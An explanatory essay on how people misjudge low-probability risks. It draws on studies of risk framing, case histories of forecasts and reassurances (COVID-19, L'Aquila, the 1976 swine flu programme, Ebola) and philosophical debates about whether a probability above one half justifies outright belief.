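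The answers about money are close to the expected loss. But if the price people would pay to avoid a shock rose in proportion to the risk, someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance would pay almost $700 to avoid a 99 percent chance. These people would pay $10. Nobody received a shock or handed over any money, so the exact sums don't mean much, but a general difficulty with percentages can't easily explain why the answers differed so much between the two kinds of loss.

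The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002) he argues that this happens when a danger arouses strong emotion, because people focus on the worst case and overlook how improbable it is. They may then demand that governments spend heavily on a small risk whose victims are easy to picture, while a larger but less dramatic risk gets nothing.

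Probability neglect and assuming that things will be fine seem like opposites, but both involve ignoring the probability. One person treats a 1 percent chance of a shock as zero, while another can think only of the shock. How someone responds may depend on whether the danger has caught their attention, so the same commuter could drive to work without a seatbelt and lose sleep over a nuclear power station.

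But that commuter may not be neglecting probability. Slovic and colleagues thought that people who feared reactor accidents believed them to be quite likely. Few people have first-hand experience of a reactor running safely, and the news covers breakdowns more than uneventful days. If so, the commuter has misjudged the probability, and better information might correct the mistake. Information would help much less with someone who would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1 percent risk as a 99 percent one.

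### Stating a risk over a longer period

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seatbelts, although most knew that belts saved lives. Slovic and colleagues estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers who leave the belt off save a little trouble on each trip and are almost never hurt as a result, so they learn from their safe trips not to bother. Campaigns that described crashes in lurid detail had not helped. If people think a crash is practically impossible, they have no reason to care how bad it would be, and making it sound more horrible may even make it seem less likely.

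Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the same figures give roughly a 1 percent chance of death and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury. Slovic and colleagues tested the two ways of stating the risk on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through a university newspaper advertisement. Of the 41 who read the single-trip figures, only 4 (about 10 percent) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who read the lifetime figures, 39 percent expected to wear one more often. They were also more likely to favour a law requiring seat belts or airbags (78 percent, compared with 54 percent of the single-trip group).

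Advice on communicating risk often starts from this study, but the study is limited evidence by itself. The experimenters told the single-trip group that belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that they were "quite important", so the advice may have had more effect than the figures. They also measured what people said they would do, and they doubted that good intentions would survive many more safe trips. They thought laws or airbags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

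Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, ran a much better test, without the advice. In one of their six online experiments, 2,076 people decided in each of 15 rounds whether to insure a house against a flood. The policy cost 450 talers, an invented currency, and a flood would do 45,000 talers of damage. Half of the participants read that the chance of a flood was 1 percent a year, and the rest read the equivalent 30-year figure, a 26 percent chance of at least one flood. About 62 percent of those given the yearly figure bought insurance in the first round, and the 30-year figure raised this by 15 percentage points. In two similar experiments the increase was about 12 points. About one participant in 100 had a chance of playing for real money, up to $95.

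The effect did not wear off over the 15 rounds, even though participants saw after each one whether there had been a flood. That had been a serious concern, because experience can quickly outweigh a description of the risk. But 15 rounds on a screen take only a few minutes, so the effect might still wear off over the decades in which a homeowner has to renew a policy.

The increase was smaller among people who knew about floods. In a sample of 1,019 people from flood-prone American counties, the 30-year figure raised purchases by about 6 percentage points. Fewer were left to persuade, because 72 percent already bought insurance when shown the yearly figure. Among those who saw a flood in the fourth round, the 30-year figure no longer raised purchases in the fifth. Many who had been insured seem to have dropped their policy right after the flood, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely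 so soon.

Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the length of the period. Compared with the yearly figure, a 5-year figure raised first-round purchases by 14 points and a 200-year figure by 17. These two effects were statistically indistinguishable, even though a 1 percent yearly risk comes to about 5 percent over 5 years and 87 percent over 200. Participants may have partly allowed for the longer period, as the last of the six experiments suggests. But they didn't fully allow for it, since they bought less often when given the yearly figure, which described the same risk as the others.

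It is less clear that the longer period corrects a mistake. The premium recurs every year, so comparing the 30-year risk of 26 percent with a single year's premium makes the policy look far better than it is. In the flood-prone counties, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people given both figures had an insurance rate 3 percentage points higher than those given only the yearly figure and 2 points lower than those given only the 30-year figure. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from useful information and part from the way a larger number looks. This matters less with seatbelts, since buckling up takes so little effort, even over 40,000 trips.

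Better information doesn't always lead to more protection. Conell-Price and Mulder (2025), in *Does Good News Wash out the Bad?*, found that homeowners who had overestimated their flood risk relative to a model's estimate lowered their own estimates when they received the information. Those who had underestimated their risk, and so most needed the information, hardly changed their minds. They had also been more confident to begin with, but the researchers found no evidence that they knew something about their houses that the model missed. The researchers predict that the information would reduce voluntary insurance among lower-risk homeowners by more than five percentage points, which may be an improvement for those who were overinsured.

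### Which side of 50 percent

Some people who read a forecast remember only which outcome is more likely. Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning the presidency just before he won it in 2016. According to *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, most people concluded from this that Trump probably wouldn't win, and were shocked when he did. Yet a 29 percent chance is higher than the chance of tossing two heads in a row, which few people find surprising.

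Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, calls this habit the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) gives the example of a 70 percent forecast of rain. People call the forecast right if it rains and wrong if it doesn't, although it should stay dry on three such days in ten.

Scott Alexander doesn't blame Silver for giving Trump a 29 percent chance of winning, or Tetlock's best forecasters for giving Brexit a 23 percent chance shortly before Britain voted for it. One reader complained that Alexander's defence made the forecasts sound wrong, and asked whether they should have been 100 percent. A single result can't show that 29 percent was the right figure, but it can help to compare forecasters. If a rival had given Trump a 1 percent chance, his victory would have been 29 times as probable on Silver's forecast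 as on the rival's, and should have raised people's confidence in Silver relative to the rival. People who check only whether a forecast was above or below 50 percent would say that both were wrong.

The habit also does harm before the result is known. "Trump probably won't win" fairly summarizes both forecasts, but a firm that acts on risks of 10 percent or more should prepare for his victory under Silver's forecast and not under the rival's. Alexander thinks many journalists left out the probability in the same way when they reported on the coronavirus early in 2020.

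His cryonics survey is weak evidence of the habit. The control group, who gave the procedure a 15 percent chance of working, consisted of people with no interest in cryonics, so the fact that they hadn't signed up is not a finding. Some may have dismissed the procedure because 15 percent is less than 50. Others may have given the 15 percent its full weight and still said no, because they didn't want to wake up among strangers in a distant century or had better uses for the money.

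## What do past reassurances and false alarms show?

The outcome of a decision doesn't prove whether the decision was good. Someone who insures a house that never burns down was not foolish to insure it, but driving home drunk is foolish even if the driver arrives safely. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Tom Chivers warned readers about this bias in UnHerd before criticising anyone's response to the coronavirus.

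It is fairer to judge a reassurance by the evidence people had, or could easily have found, when they gave it than by the outcome. One disaster doesn't refute a 3 percent forecast, nor does a quiet outcome show that people were right to take no precautions. The outcome is some evidence about the forecast, as with Nate Silver's 2016 forecast, but it can't show by itself whether a precaution was worth taking at the time.

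### COVID-19 in February 2020

On 20 February 2020, a group of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran the same question as *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). The World Health Organization's count had passed 200,000 by 19 March. Investors did not foresee this either. The stock market reached a record high on 12 February, according to *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*.

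Some journalists were more reassuring than a low probability of disaster could justify. A tweet from the news site Vox on 31 January read, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." PJ Media's *The Great Pestilence Panic of 2020* (2020) opened with a mock tribute to millions of imaginary Americans killed by Ebola in 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *International overreaction to the coronavirus is more dangerous than the virus itself* (2020) made a real argument about costs, that travel bans would do great economic damage without containing the virus. It also reassured readers that most people who caught the virus recovered. That was true, but a disease that 99 percent of patients survive would kill 3.3 million people if all 330 million Americans caught it.

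The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* argues that critics picked the worst headlines. Reassurances were only part of the coverage. Vox's reassuring tweet linked to a more cautious article, and three days later Vox tweeted that the virus was on track to become a pandemic. The Washington Post told readers that flu was a bigger threat, but it also ran several warnings in January.

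Scott Alexander argues that the worst failure over the coronavirus pandemic was in how people acted on its probability. He thinks the pandemic was hard to forecast and that even good forecasters could reasonably have missed it. But if "coronavirus probably won't be a disaster" meant that the chance of disaster was 10 percent, he thinks the headline should have been that there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. Instead, people waited for proof. He compares saying there was no reason to panic because America had only ten cases to saying there is no reason to panic about an asteroid because it is still several weeks away.

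His best example is an article that the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote for Vox on 6 February. She thought the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and that officials should stop telling people not to worry. A follow-up article urged readers to buy food and essential supplies. Her forecast was wrong, and millions died, far more than the tens of thousands she had guessed might die if containment failed. Her advice was still good, because stocking a cupboard costs little and she had not treated "probably" as "certainly". Sandman, a risk communication expert whom Piper quoted, had likewise called buying masks early "provident, not panicky" (Sandman, 2020).

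Scott Aaronson's *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) gives Alexander some support. Aaronson, a computer scientist, told a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By the middle or end of the month he accepted that millions might die, but he took several more weeks to feel or act as though it mattered.

The rival explanation is that the forecast was unreasonably low. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* describes 3 percent as about as low as anyone would go without claiming certainty, and notes that the superforecasters saw no reason to revise it over the next two weeks. Scientific American's *Uncertainty in a Time of Coronavirus* reported that the virus was spreading in Italy, Iran, South Korea and Spain during that time.

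*A failure of prediction?* lists ten ways the virus could have escaped control, such as spreading before people had symptoms or reaching a country too poor to notice it in time. If each had a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would happen was about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). They were not independent, and some would have made containment harder without defeating it. But the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had said on 4 February that his team thought only one in four cases outside China was being found, and health workers cannot isolate people they don't know are infected. The writer recalls putting the chance of wide spread at about 80 percent, but wrote the essay after the pandemic had begun, when such a figure was easier to defend.

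Later forecasts also suggest that the numbers were too low. On 13 March, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), the superforecasters still gave only a 13 percent chance of passing 200,000 cases in the following week. The count was 125,288 and had risen by about 7,000 in a day. Eurasia Group calculated that at this rate it would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. But epidemics tend to grow by a percentage, and 7,000 was an increase of almost 6 percent. At 6 percent a day, the count would reach about 200,000 in eight days, and the daily increase was rising. Even without hindsight, 13 percent looks too low. Chivers reports that a few days later, 18 experts forecast an average of 20,000 confirmed American cases by 29 March. There were 122,653, and only three of the experts had included so high a number in their worst case.

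The 3 percent forecast was about how many cases would be reported by a certain date, so neither side can treat it as the probability of a disastrous pandemic. A forecaster could expect the virus to spread everywhere and still think that reported cases would take more than a month to reach 200,000.

How much the forecast probability mattered depends on the precaution. Suppose that a pandemic would cost a country £1,000 billion. If protective equipment costs £1 billion and prevents 5 percent of that loss, it is worth buying when the chance of a pandemic is above 2 percent. If closing schools and businesses early costs £100 billion and prevents half of the loss, it is worth doing only when the chance is above 20 percent. A government that put the risk at 3 percent should then have bought the equipment but kept schools and businesses open. Alexander is therefore right about cheap precautions,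 which were worth taking even if the low forecast was reasonable. His case for stopping large gatherings, which he makes using probabilities of 10 or 20 percent, is less secure at 3 percent.

The two failures can also be hard to separate. In early March, one of Aaronson's readers reasoned that every American would catch the virus and 1 percent would die, which made about 3 million deaths. That sounded crazy to him, so he publicly forecast 30,000, and wrote at the time that he was "chickening out". His low forecast resulted from his reluctance to believe the calculation, so it can't also explain that reluctance. Alexander suggests that the people who prepared early may have given a pandemic the same probability as everyone else but used that probability better. But he doesn't show what probabilities they gave, and some of them may have thought a pandemic more likely.

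### L'Aquila in 2009

A swarm of small earthquakes began near the Italian city of L'Aquila in January 2009. On 6 April a much larger one, of magnitude 6.3, killed 309 people. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the swarm had raised the daily chance of an earthquake that large from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The danger was five times as great as usual, but one was still extremely unlikely on any given day.

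A third model gave a much higher figure, 0.45 percent just before the earthquake, because it also allowed for the growing share of larger tremors in the swarm. Gulia and colleagues calculated that this was enough to justify a short evacuation. But they built the model years later, knowing what had happened, so it is a poor standard for judging officials in 2009. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) used more conventional methods and found that evacuation was rarely worth its cost. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

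So officials may have been right not to evacuate the city, but that does not by itself justify what they told residents. Thomas Jordan, the seismologist who chaired the international commission that Italy set up after the disaster, describes what happened in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). A local laboratory technician had been issuing earthquake predictions based on radon gas, and some people had left their towns because of them. At least two of the predictions were false alarms. The head of the Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a wiretapped call beforehand, he told a local official that the meeting was meant to reassure the public.

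The experts concluded that a swarm of small tremors was not a sure sign of a large earthquake, which Jordan considers correct but incomplete. But the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a press conference that "the scientific community tells us there is no danger", because the tremors were releasing energy. In fact, the probability of a large earthquake was small but not zero, and the swarm had increased it. Jordan thinks the technician's predictions had drawn the authorities into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a large earthquake was coming, when they should have been explaining the increased danger and how to prepare for it.

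People in that part of Italy customarily slept outside after strong tremors. Late on 5 April, after a magnitude 3.9 tremor, Vincenzo Vittorini, his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter discussed whether to sleep outside. He remembered hearing that each shock made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay in. Their building collapsed a few hours later, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

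Suppose someone in a weak building had a 1 in 20 chance of dying if a large earthquake struck. If the chance of such an earthquake was 1 in 10,000, staying in that night carried a 1 in 200,000 chance of death. Some people would accept that risk to avoid a cold night in a car. At the later estimate of 0.45 percent, the chance of death would have been about 1 in 4,400, and few people would have accepted it if they had known. In either case, the family needed to hear that the danger was small but higher than usual, because they knew better than any official how hard a night outside would be for them.

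In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecution had accused the defendants of giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Jordan also opposed the prosecutions, which he thought punished people acting in good faith for the failings of a stressed system. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, who had told people there was no danger, but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

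### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, an influenza virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the epidemic never came. The government halted the programme in December after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists later estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

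The odds usually attributed to the experts run from about 2 to 20 percent, so Ford was preparing for something that probably would not happen. That alone doesn't make the plan a mistake. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and timely vaccination would have saved half of them. At 2 percent, the vaccine would save 500 lives on average, and at 20 percent it would save 5,000. Most people recover from Guillain-Barré syndrome, so even at 2 percent the expected benefit would have been greater than the harm, leaving money aside. The death figures are invented, and a milder pandemic or a slower programme could reverse the answer. But the absence of an epidemic does not by itself settle whether the plan was a mistake.

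A better criticism is that officials committed themselves in March to more than they had to decide then, and made no proper plan to reconsider. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg made this criticism in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their review of the programme for the government. The government could have made the vaccine at once and waited for further outbreaks before giving it to people. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory committee, had leaned towards this.

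By October, the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an epidemic. The probability of a pandemic was therefore much lower than in March, while the risk of a rare side effect had not changed. Making vaccine and injecting it into healthy people are also separate decisions, with different downsides and different thresholds for action. Supporters of the original plan could reply that influenza spreads quickly and immunity takes time to develop, so waiting for a second outbreak might have meant vaccinating too late. That argument was strong in the spring, when nobody knew whether the virus was spreading undetected, but it weakened with each month that passed without anyone finding the virus.

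Vague language made the problem worse. The memorandum recommending the programme referred to a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, which could mean a probability of 2 percent or 60 percent. Officials who start with a number can see when new evidence has moved it below their threshold, which is harder to judge with a phrase like "strong possibility".

### Ebola in 2014

Vaccination can't explain why swine flu didn't spread widely in 1976, because the virus had disappeared before vaccinations began. The forecast for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa is harder to judge, because the response to it may have helped make it wrong.

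In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* recounts that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci publicised the projection and warned that global institutions were failing. In the end there were only about 30,000 cases, nearly all in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

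The CDC estimated that 1.4 million people would catch Ebola if neither behaviour nor the medical response changed, a figure that included a large allowance for unreported cases. In the same modelling, the epidemic shrank once about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or somewhere else where they were unlikely to infect others. Health workers then opened more beds, traced contacts and buried the dead more safely, and people stopped touching the sick. Because behaviour and the medical response changed, the final count can't show whether the projection would have been right if they hadn't.

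However, the response doesn't explain the whole difference. Cases in Liberia were falling before most of the treatment units built by the American military had opened, and The New York Times reported in 2015 that nine of the eleven never treated an Ebola patient. Liberians had changed their behaviour, and some would have done so without any foreign warning, because they could see their neighbours dying. A projection that assumes people will not react to an epidemic will usually be too high. Ioannidis (2020) gives an example of a worst case that was far too high. Forecasts of British deaths from mad cow disease went up to 150,000, but the eventual number was close to the lowest estimate of 50. Ioannidis accepts that a frightening forecast may encourage better hygiene, but thinks it becomes dangerous when leaders treat it as certain.

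Even someone who thought the CDC's worst case very unlikely had reason to act, because a 5 percent chance of a million cases is 50,000 expected cases, more than the epidemic eventually caused. Alexander uses a similar argument to defend Tufekci, who also warned early about the coronavirus. If her warnings are counted as forecasts, she was right once in two attempts, but both times she was saying that a disaster might happen and that governments should prepare.

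Some people learned the wrong lesson from Ebola. PJ Media used it as proof that fears of a new virus were silly, ignoring the work done to stop Ebola. The Spectator describes more careful sceptics who knew that hard work had contained both Ebola and SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, but were sure that it would succeed again. They had better reasons for optimism, but their argument still depended on governments taking the new virus seriously enough to repeat the work.

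### What four chosen cases can establish

People remember these episodes because something unusual happened. Officials gave reassurances before two disasters, and in the other two cases the alarm was much larger than the event. These episodes leave out the most common case, in which someone says that all will be well and it is. Earthquake swarms are frequent around L'Aquila, and few people write about the ones that stop without a disaster. If officials reassured residents during 100 swarms and only one led to a disaster, a history of disasters would include only the reassurance that was wrong. The same selection affects how people are judged. A reader of Aaronson's essay pointed out that he had praised the unconventional thinkers who were right about the coronavirus without counting those who were wrong.

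We therefore can't use the cases to work out how often reassurances fail or whether governments generally worry too much or too little. Nor do the cases show that false alarms are a sign of bad judgement. If a government rightly takes precautions against every 10 percent risk, nine in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary. Chivers thinks officials and journalists keep quiet because they will look foolish nine times for each time they are right.

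A few cases can still refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. L'Aquila refutes the rule that it is safe to tell people there is no danger whenever a disaster is very unlikely. The 1976 programme refutes the opposite rule, that a serious enough threat justifies the largest available precaution without further thought. Neither case shows where the threshold should have been.

To judge how accurate forecasters are, researchers would need forecasts made in advance, with probabilities attached, including all the ones nobody remembers. Jordan's commission recommended keeping such records for earthquakes and continually testing the models against them. This takes a very long time for rare disasters. If a forecaster gives 100 separate dangers a 3 percent chance each, about three should happen. But if the true chance is 6 percent, there is still about a 14 percent chance that three or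 fewer will happen. Researchers have far fewer than 100 comparable pandemics to check.

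## Does a probability above one half justify belief?

A forecaster might give each of 100 independent dangers a 3 percent chance. The forecaster may say of each one, "I don't believe this will happen", and yet be about 95 percent confident that at least one will (1 − 0.97^100). Whether both attitudes are reasonable depends on how credence (degree of confidence) relates to outright belief (simply believing a claim).

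People who use the "most likely fine" argument may rely on the same relation without noticing, because people normally plan around what they believe. So one way to defend the argument is to show that a probability above one half justifies belief.

The simplest theory that could support this is the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named in 1993 after similar remarks by John Locke. It holds that a rational person believes a claim outright exactly when their credence in it reaches some threshold between one half and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, the thesis leaves the threshold open. A threshold of 51 percent is very permissive, while 95 or 99 percent is more demanding. Only a threshold close to one half would let someone believe a claim just because it is more likely than not.

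### The lottery paradox

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that the thesis conflicts with two other plausible rules: a person's beliefs should be consistent, and someone who believes each of several claims should believe that all of them are true. A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner illustrates the conflict when the threshold is 99 percent.

1. Ticket 1 has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, so by the Lockean thesis you should believe that it will lose.
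2. The same goes for every other ticket, so you should believe of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose.
3. If you believe each of these claims, you should believe them all together, so you should believe that every ticket will lose.
4. You also know that one ticket will win, so your beliefs contradict each other.

A threshold of 99.95 percent avoids the contradiction for this lottery, but not for one with 10,000 tickets. Any threshold below 100 percent fails for a large enough lottery.

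Kyburg gave up the rule in step 3. He held that you may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. This fits how the forecaster talks about the 100 dangers, but a lot of ordinary reasoning combines beliefs. Someone who believes that the train leaves at nine and that the walk to the station takes ten minutes has to combine them to know when to set off.

Many other philosophers reject step 1 instead, and with it the simple threshold. John Pollock, Sharon Ryan and Igor Douven kept the threshold for most claims but made an exception for groups of claims that undermine one another. The claims about the tickets form such a group: if the other 999 tickets lose, the remaining one must win. Kevin Korb showed that this exception excludes far too much, because it covers any claim that is probable but not certain, such as the claim that a bridge will hold. The claims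 "either the bridge will fall or ticket 1 will lose", "either the bridge will fall or ticket 2 will lose" and so on are each highly probable. But if they are all true and the bridge holds, every ticket loses, which is impossible. So the claim about the bridge also belongs to a group of claims that undermine one another.

Hannes Leitgeb holds that you may believe something only if your credence in it would stay high, at least above one half, after you learned anything that you don't already disbelieve. If you learned that the winner of a fair lottery was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, your credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall to one half, so his rule doesn't allow you to believe beforehand that it will lose. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin object that almost no beliefs would survive this rule in some ordinary situations. They imagine a doctor who thinks a patient has a 1/2 chance of living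 exactly one month, a 1/4 chance of living exactly two, and so on. She is more than 99.9 percent confident that he will die within a year, but Leitgeb's rule doesn't allow her to believe it.

Under Lin and Kelly's own rule, you rule out a possible answer to a question if another answer is more than, say, ten times as probable. In a lottery where every ticket has the same chance of winning, you can't rule any of them out, so the paradox doesn't arise.

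Lara Buchak thinks that credence alone can't determine whether a belief is justified, because the kind of evidence also matters. Suppose a bus hit your parked car during the night. If you know only that the blue company runs 90 percent of the local buses, she thinks you should not believe outright that a blue bus did it. If an eyewitness who is right 90 percent of the time says that the bus was blue, she thinks you may believe it. Your credence is 0.9 in both cases. People's evidence that a danger will pass is often statistical, like the evidence about the bus company. Most earthquake swarms end without a disaster, but on Buchak's view that may not entitle anyone near L'Aquila to believe that the current one will.

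Richard Jeffrey abandoned the concept of outright belief. He suspected that credences and utilities could serve all its useful purposes, and the calculations about flood barriers and blood clots did not require it.

### Four hazards that are each "probably fine"

Suppose a householder thinks each of four events has a 20 percent chance of happening this year: the boiler fails, the roof leaks, the car needs a major repair, or the washing machine breaks. Each item will probably be fine. But if the events are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent, which leaves about a 59 percent chance of at least one.

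With a belief threshold just above one half, the householder should believe of each mishap that it won't happen, and also believe that at least one will. These beliefs can't all be true, just as in the lottery. A threshold of 75 percent removes the contradiction, because the householder then has no belief about whether the year will pass without a repair. But a plan that depends on all four beliefs about the mishaps being true will still probably fail.

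Kyburg would let the householder hold the four beliefs as long as they don't combine them. But drawing up a budget does combine them, because someone who leaves out each repair as unlikely sets aside nothing for repairs. If each repair costs £1,000, the average annual bill is £800. A reserve of £1,000 would be enough in about 82 percent of years, whichever of the four things broke.

Leitgeb's rule is very strict here. If the householder distinguishes all 16 combinations of mishaps, they may believe only that the four won't all happen. Lin and Kelly's rule keeps beliefs consistent, but it can be lax enough to allow belief in a good outcome that probably won't happen. A year without mishaps has a 41 percent chance, which is four times the chance of a year in which only the boiler fails, or only the roof leaks. If the householder rules out any combination less than a third as probable as another,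 the only one left is that nothing will go wrong. If the threshold is a fifth instead, they may believe only that there will be at most one mishap.

The 59 percent figure depends on the hazards being independent. If one storm would cause all four, the chance of at least one could be as low as 20 percent. If no two could happen in the same year, it would be 80 percent. The householder can't work out that chance from four separate judgments of "probably fine".

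### Belief as a best guess

Perhaps these theories set the standard for belief too high. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is Weak*, argue that believing a claim, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

Their evidence is about what sounds right in English. "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, whereas "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. It also seems reasonable to believe that a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning will lose, but not to assert flatly that it will. And "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". Linguists call this neg-raising, and it also happens with "want" and "recommend", but not with stronger expressions such as "need", "demand" and "be certain".

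Holguín (2022) goes further in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, arguing that it can be reasonable to think something that is probably false. If one woman holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each, it is reasonable to say "I think she'll win". Holguín argues that there is no minimum probability. If someone holds 10 of 1,000 tickets and everyone else holds one, it is still reasonable to think that person will win. On his theory, to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and people may also decline to guess.

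But Holguín does not treat such a guess as something to rely on. Someone who holds one of the 100 tickets in a lottery may think that it will lose, but should not take this for granted when deciding whether to sell it for a penny. If the prize is £1,000, the ticket is worth £10 on average.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain why improbable guesses can be sensible. Latif has offers from four law schools, and the choices of past applicants suggest a 38 percent chance that he will go to Yale, 30 percent for Harvard, 20 percent for Stanford and 12 percent for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard", which has a 68 percent chance of being true. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is an odd guess, although its chance is 70 percent. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and they score a guess as:

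P × J^Q

P is the probability that the guess is true, and Q is the proportion of the possible answers that it rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values an informative answer. If J is 5, "Yale" scores 0.38 × 5^0.75 = 1.27 and "Yale or Harvard" scores 0.68 × 5^0.5 = 1.52. If J is 12, "Yale" scores higher, at 2.45 compared with 2.36. The formula does not include the practical consequences of a wrong guess, and Dorst and Mandelkern say that J does not simply follow the practical stakes.

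The best guess also depends on the question. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent chance of recovering from an operation without complications, and three possible complications have chances of 25, 20 and 15 percent. Only one of them can occur. If the surgeon asks which of the four outcomes the patient expects, "I think I'll recover without complications" is a good answer. If the surgeon asks whether there will be a complication, the patient should say "I think so", because the chance is 60 percent. The patient's evidence is the same in both cases, so someone who wants a comforting belief can get one by choosing which question to ask.

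### Belief as something to rely on

Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, doubts that the linguistic evidence shows ordinary belief to be weak. People often say "I believe" to soften a claim, and such a sentence may sound fine because of what the speaker is hinting at, even if it is literally false. In Clarke's example, Abraham Lincoln asked Congressman Thaddeus Stevens whether Senator Simon Cameron would steal, and Stevens supposedly answered that Cameron "would not steal a red-hot stove". Stevens meant that Cameron was a thief, and the remark would have made that point just as well if Cameron would have taken the stove too. Similarly, people who say "I believe it's raining" may be hinting that they have some evidence of rain, without believing that it is raining.

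Clarke also argues that several other everyday expressions for belief fail the tests that "believe" and "think" pass. So even if those two words are weak, English speakers may also have a stronger notion of belief. He admits that this defends the stronger notion against an argument but does not establish it. *Belief is Weak* may still be right about how people use those words, which is enough to cause trouble when someone says "I believe it will be fine".

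In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) suggests that to believe a claim outright, which is the stronger sense of belief, is to be disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. In his example, Lottie has one of 10,000 lottery tickets. She knows that it has a 99.99 percent chance of losing and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket then wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, though she would have been if she had believed that her ticket would lose. So a credence of 0.9999 is not enough for outright belief.

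A defender of the Lockean thesis could reply that Lottie did believe her ticket would lose, whatever she told herself, and was reasonably mistaken. Even so, someone who relied on "my ticket will lose" would have no reason to keep the ticket, while someone who relied on "my ticket has a 99.99 percent chance of losing" could work out what it was worth.

### What the belief permits

If belief is weak, "I believe it will be fine" can be true when the chance of a good outcome is 51 percent, or even lower if every other outcome is less likely still. But a weak belief permits very little. A householder who believes the boiler will last the year can still save for a new one without contradiction. A strong belief does permit planning around the good outcome, but a 51 percent chance is not enough for a strong belief. The "most likely fine" argument can seem to work because the speaker switches between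 the two senses, forming the belief as a best guess and then relying on it as if it were established.

Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, similarly separate what people merely think, such as that it will rain this month, from what they are sure of, such as their own names. They argue that both matter to action, but in quite different ways. A horse race described by Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, can illustrate the difference. Ajax has a 40 percent chance of winning, and the next most likely winner, Benji, has 38 percent. If guessing is free and a correct guess wins a prize, people should name Ajax, but if they bet £10 on him at even money, they will lose £2 on average.

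A defender of the argument could set the threshold for belief at 95 or 99 percent. Beliefs that met it would seldom be false, and would be good enough for most everyday plans. But this gives up the original argument, because knowing that a good outcome is more likely than not would no longer justify believing it will happen. People would need evidence that the chance of a bad outcome was at most 5 or 1 percent, depending on the threshold.

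It also only postpones the trouble with several hazards:

| Chance of escaping each hazard | Independent hazards needed to make at least one more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 51 percent | 2 |
| 80 percent | 4 |
| 95 percent | 14 |
| 99 percent | 69 |

If belief requires a probability of at least 95 percent, the belief that all will be well stops being justified long before the fourteenth hazard. Two 5 percent hazards already reduce the chance of escaping both to about 90 percent.

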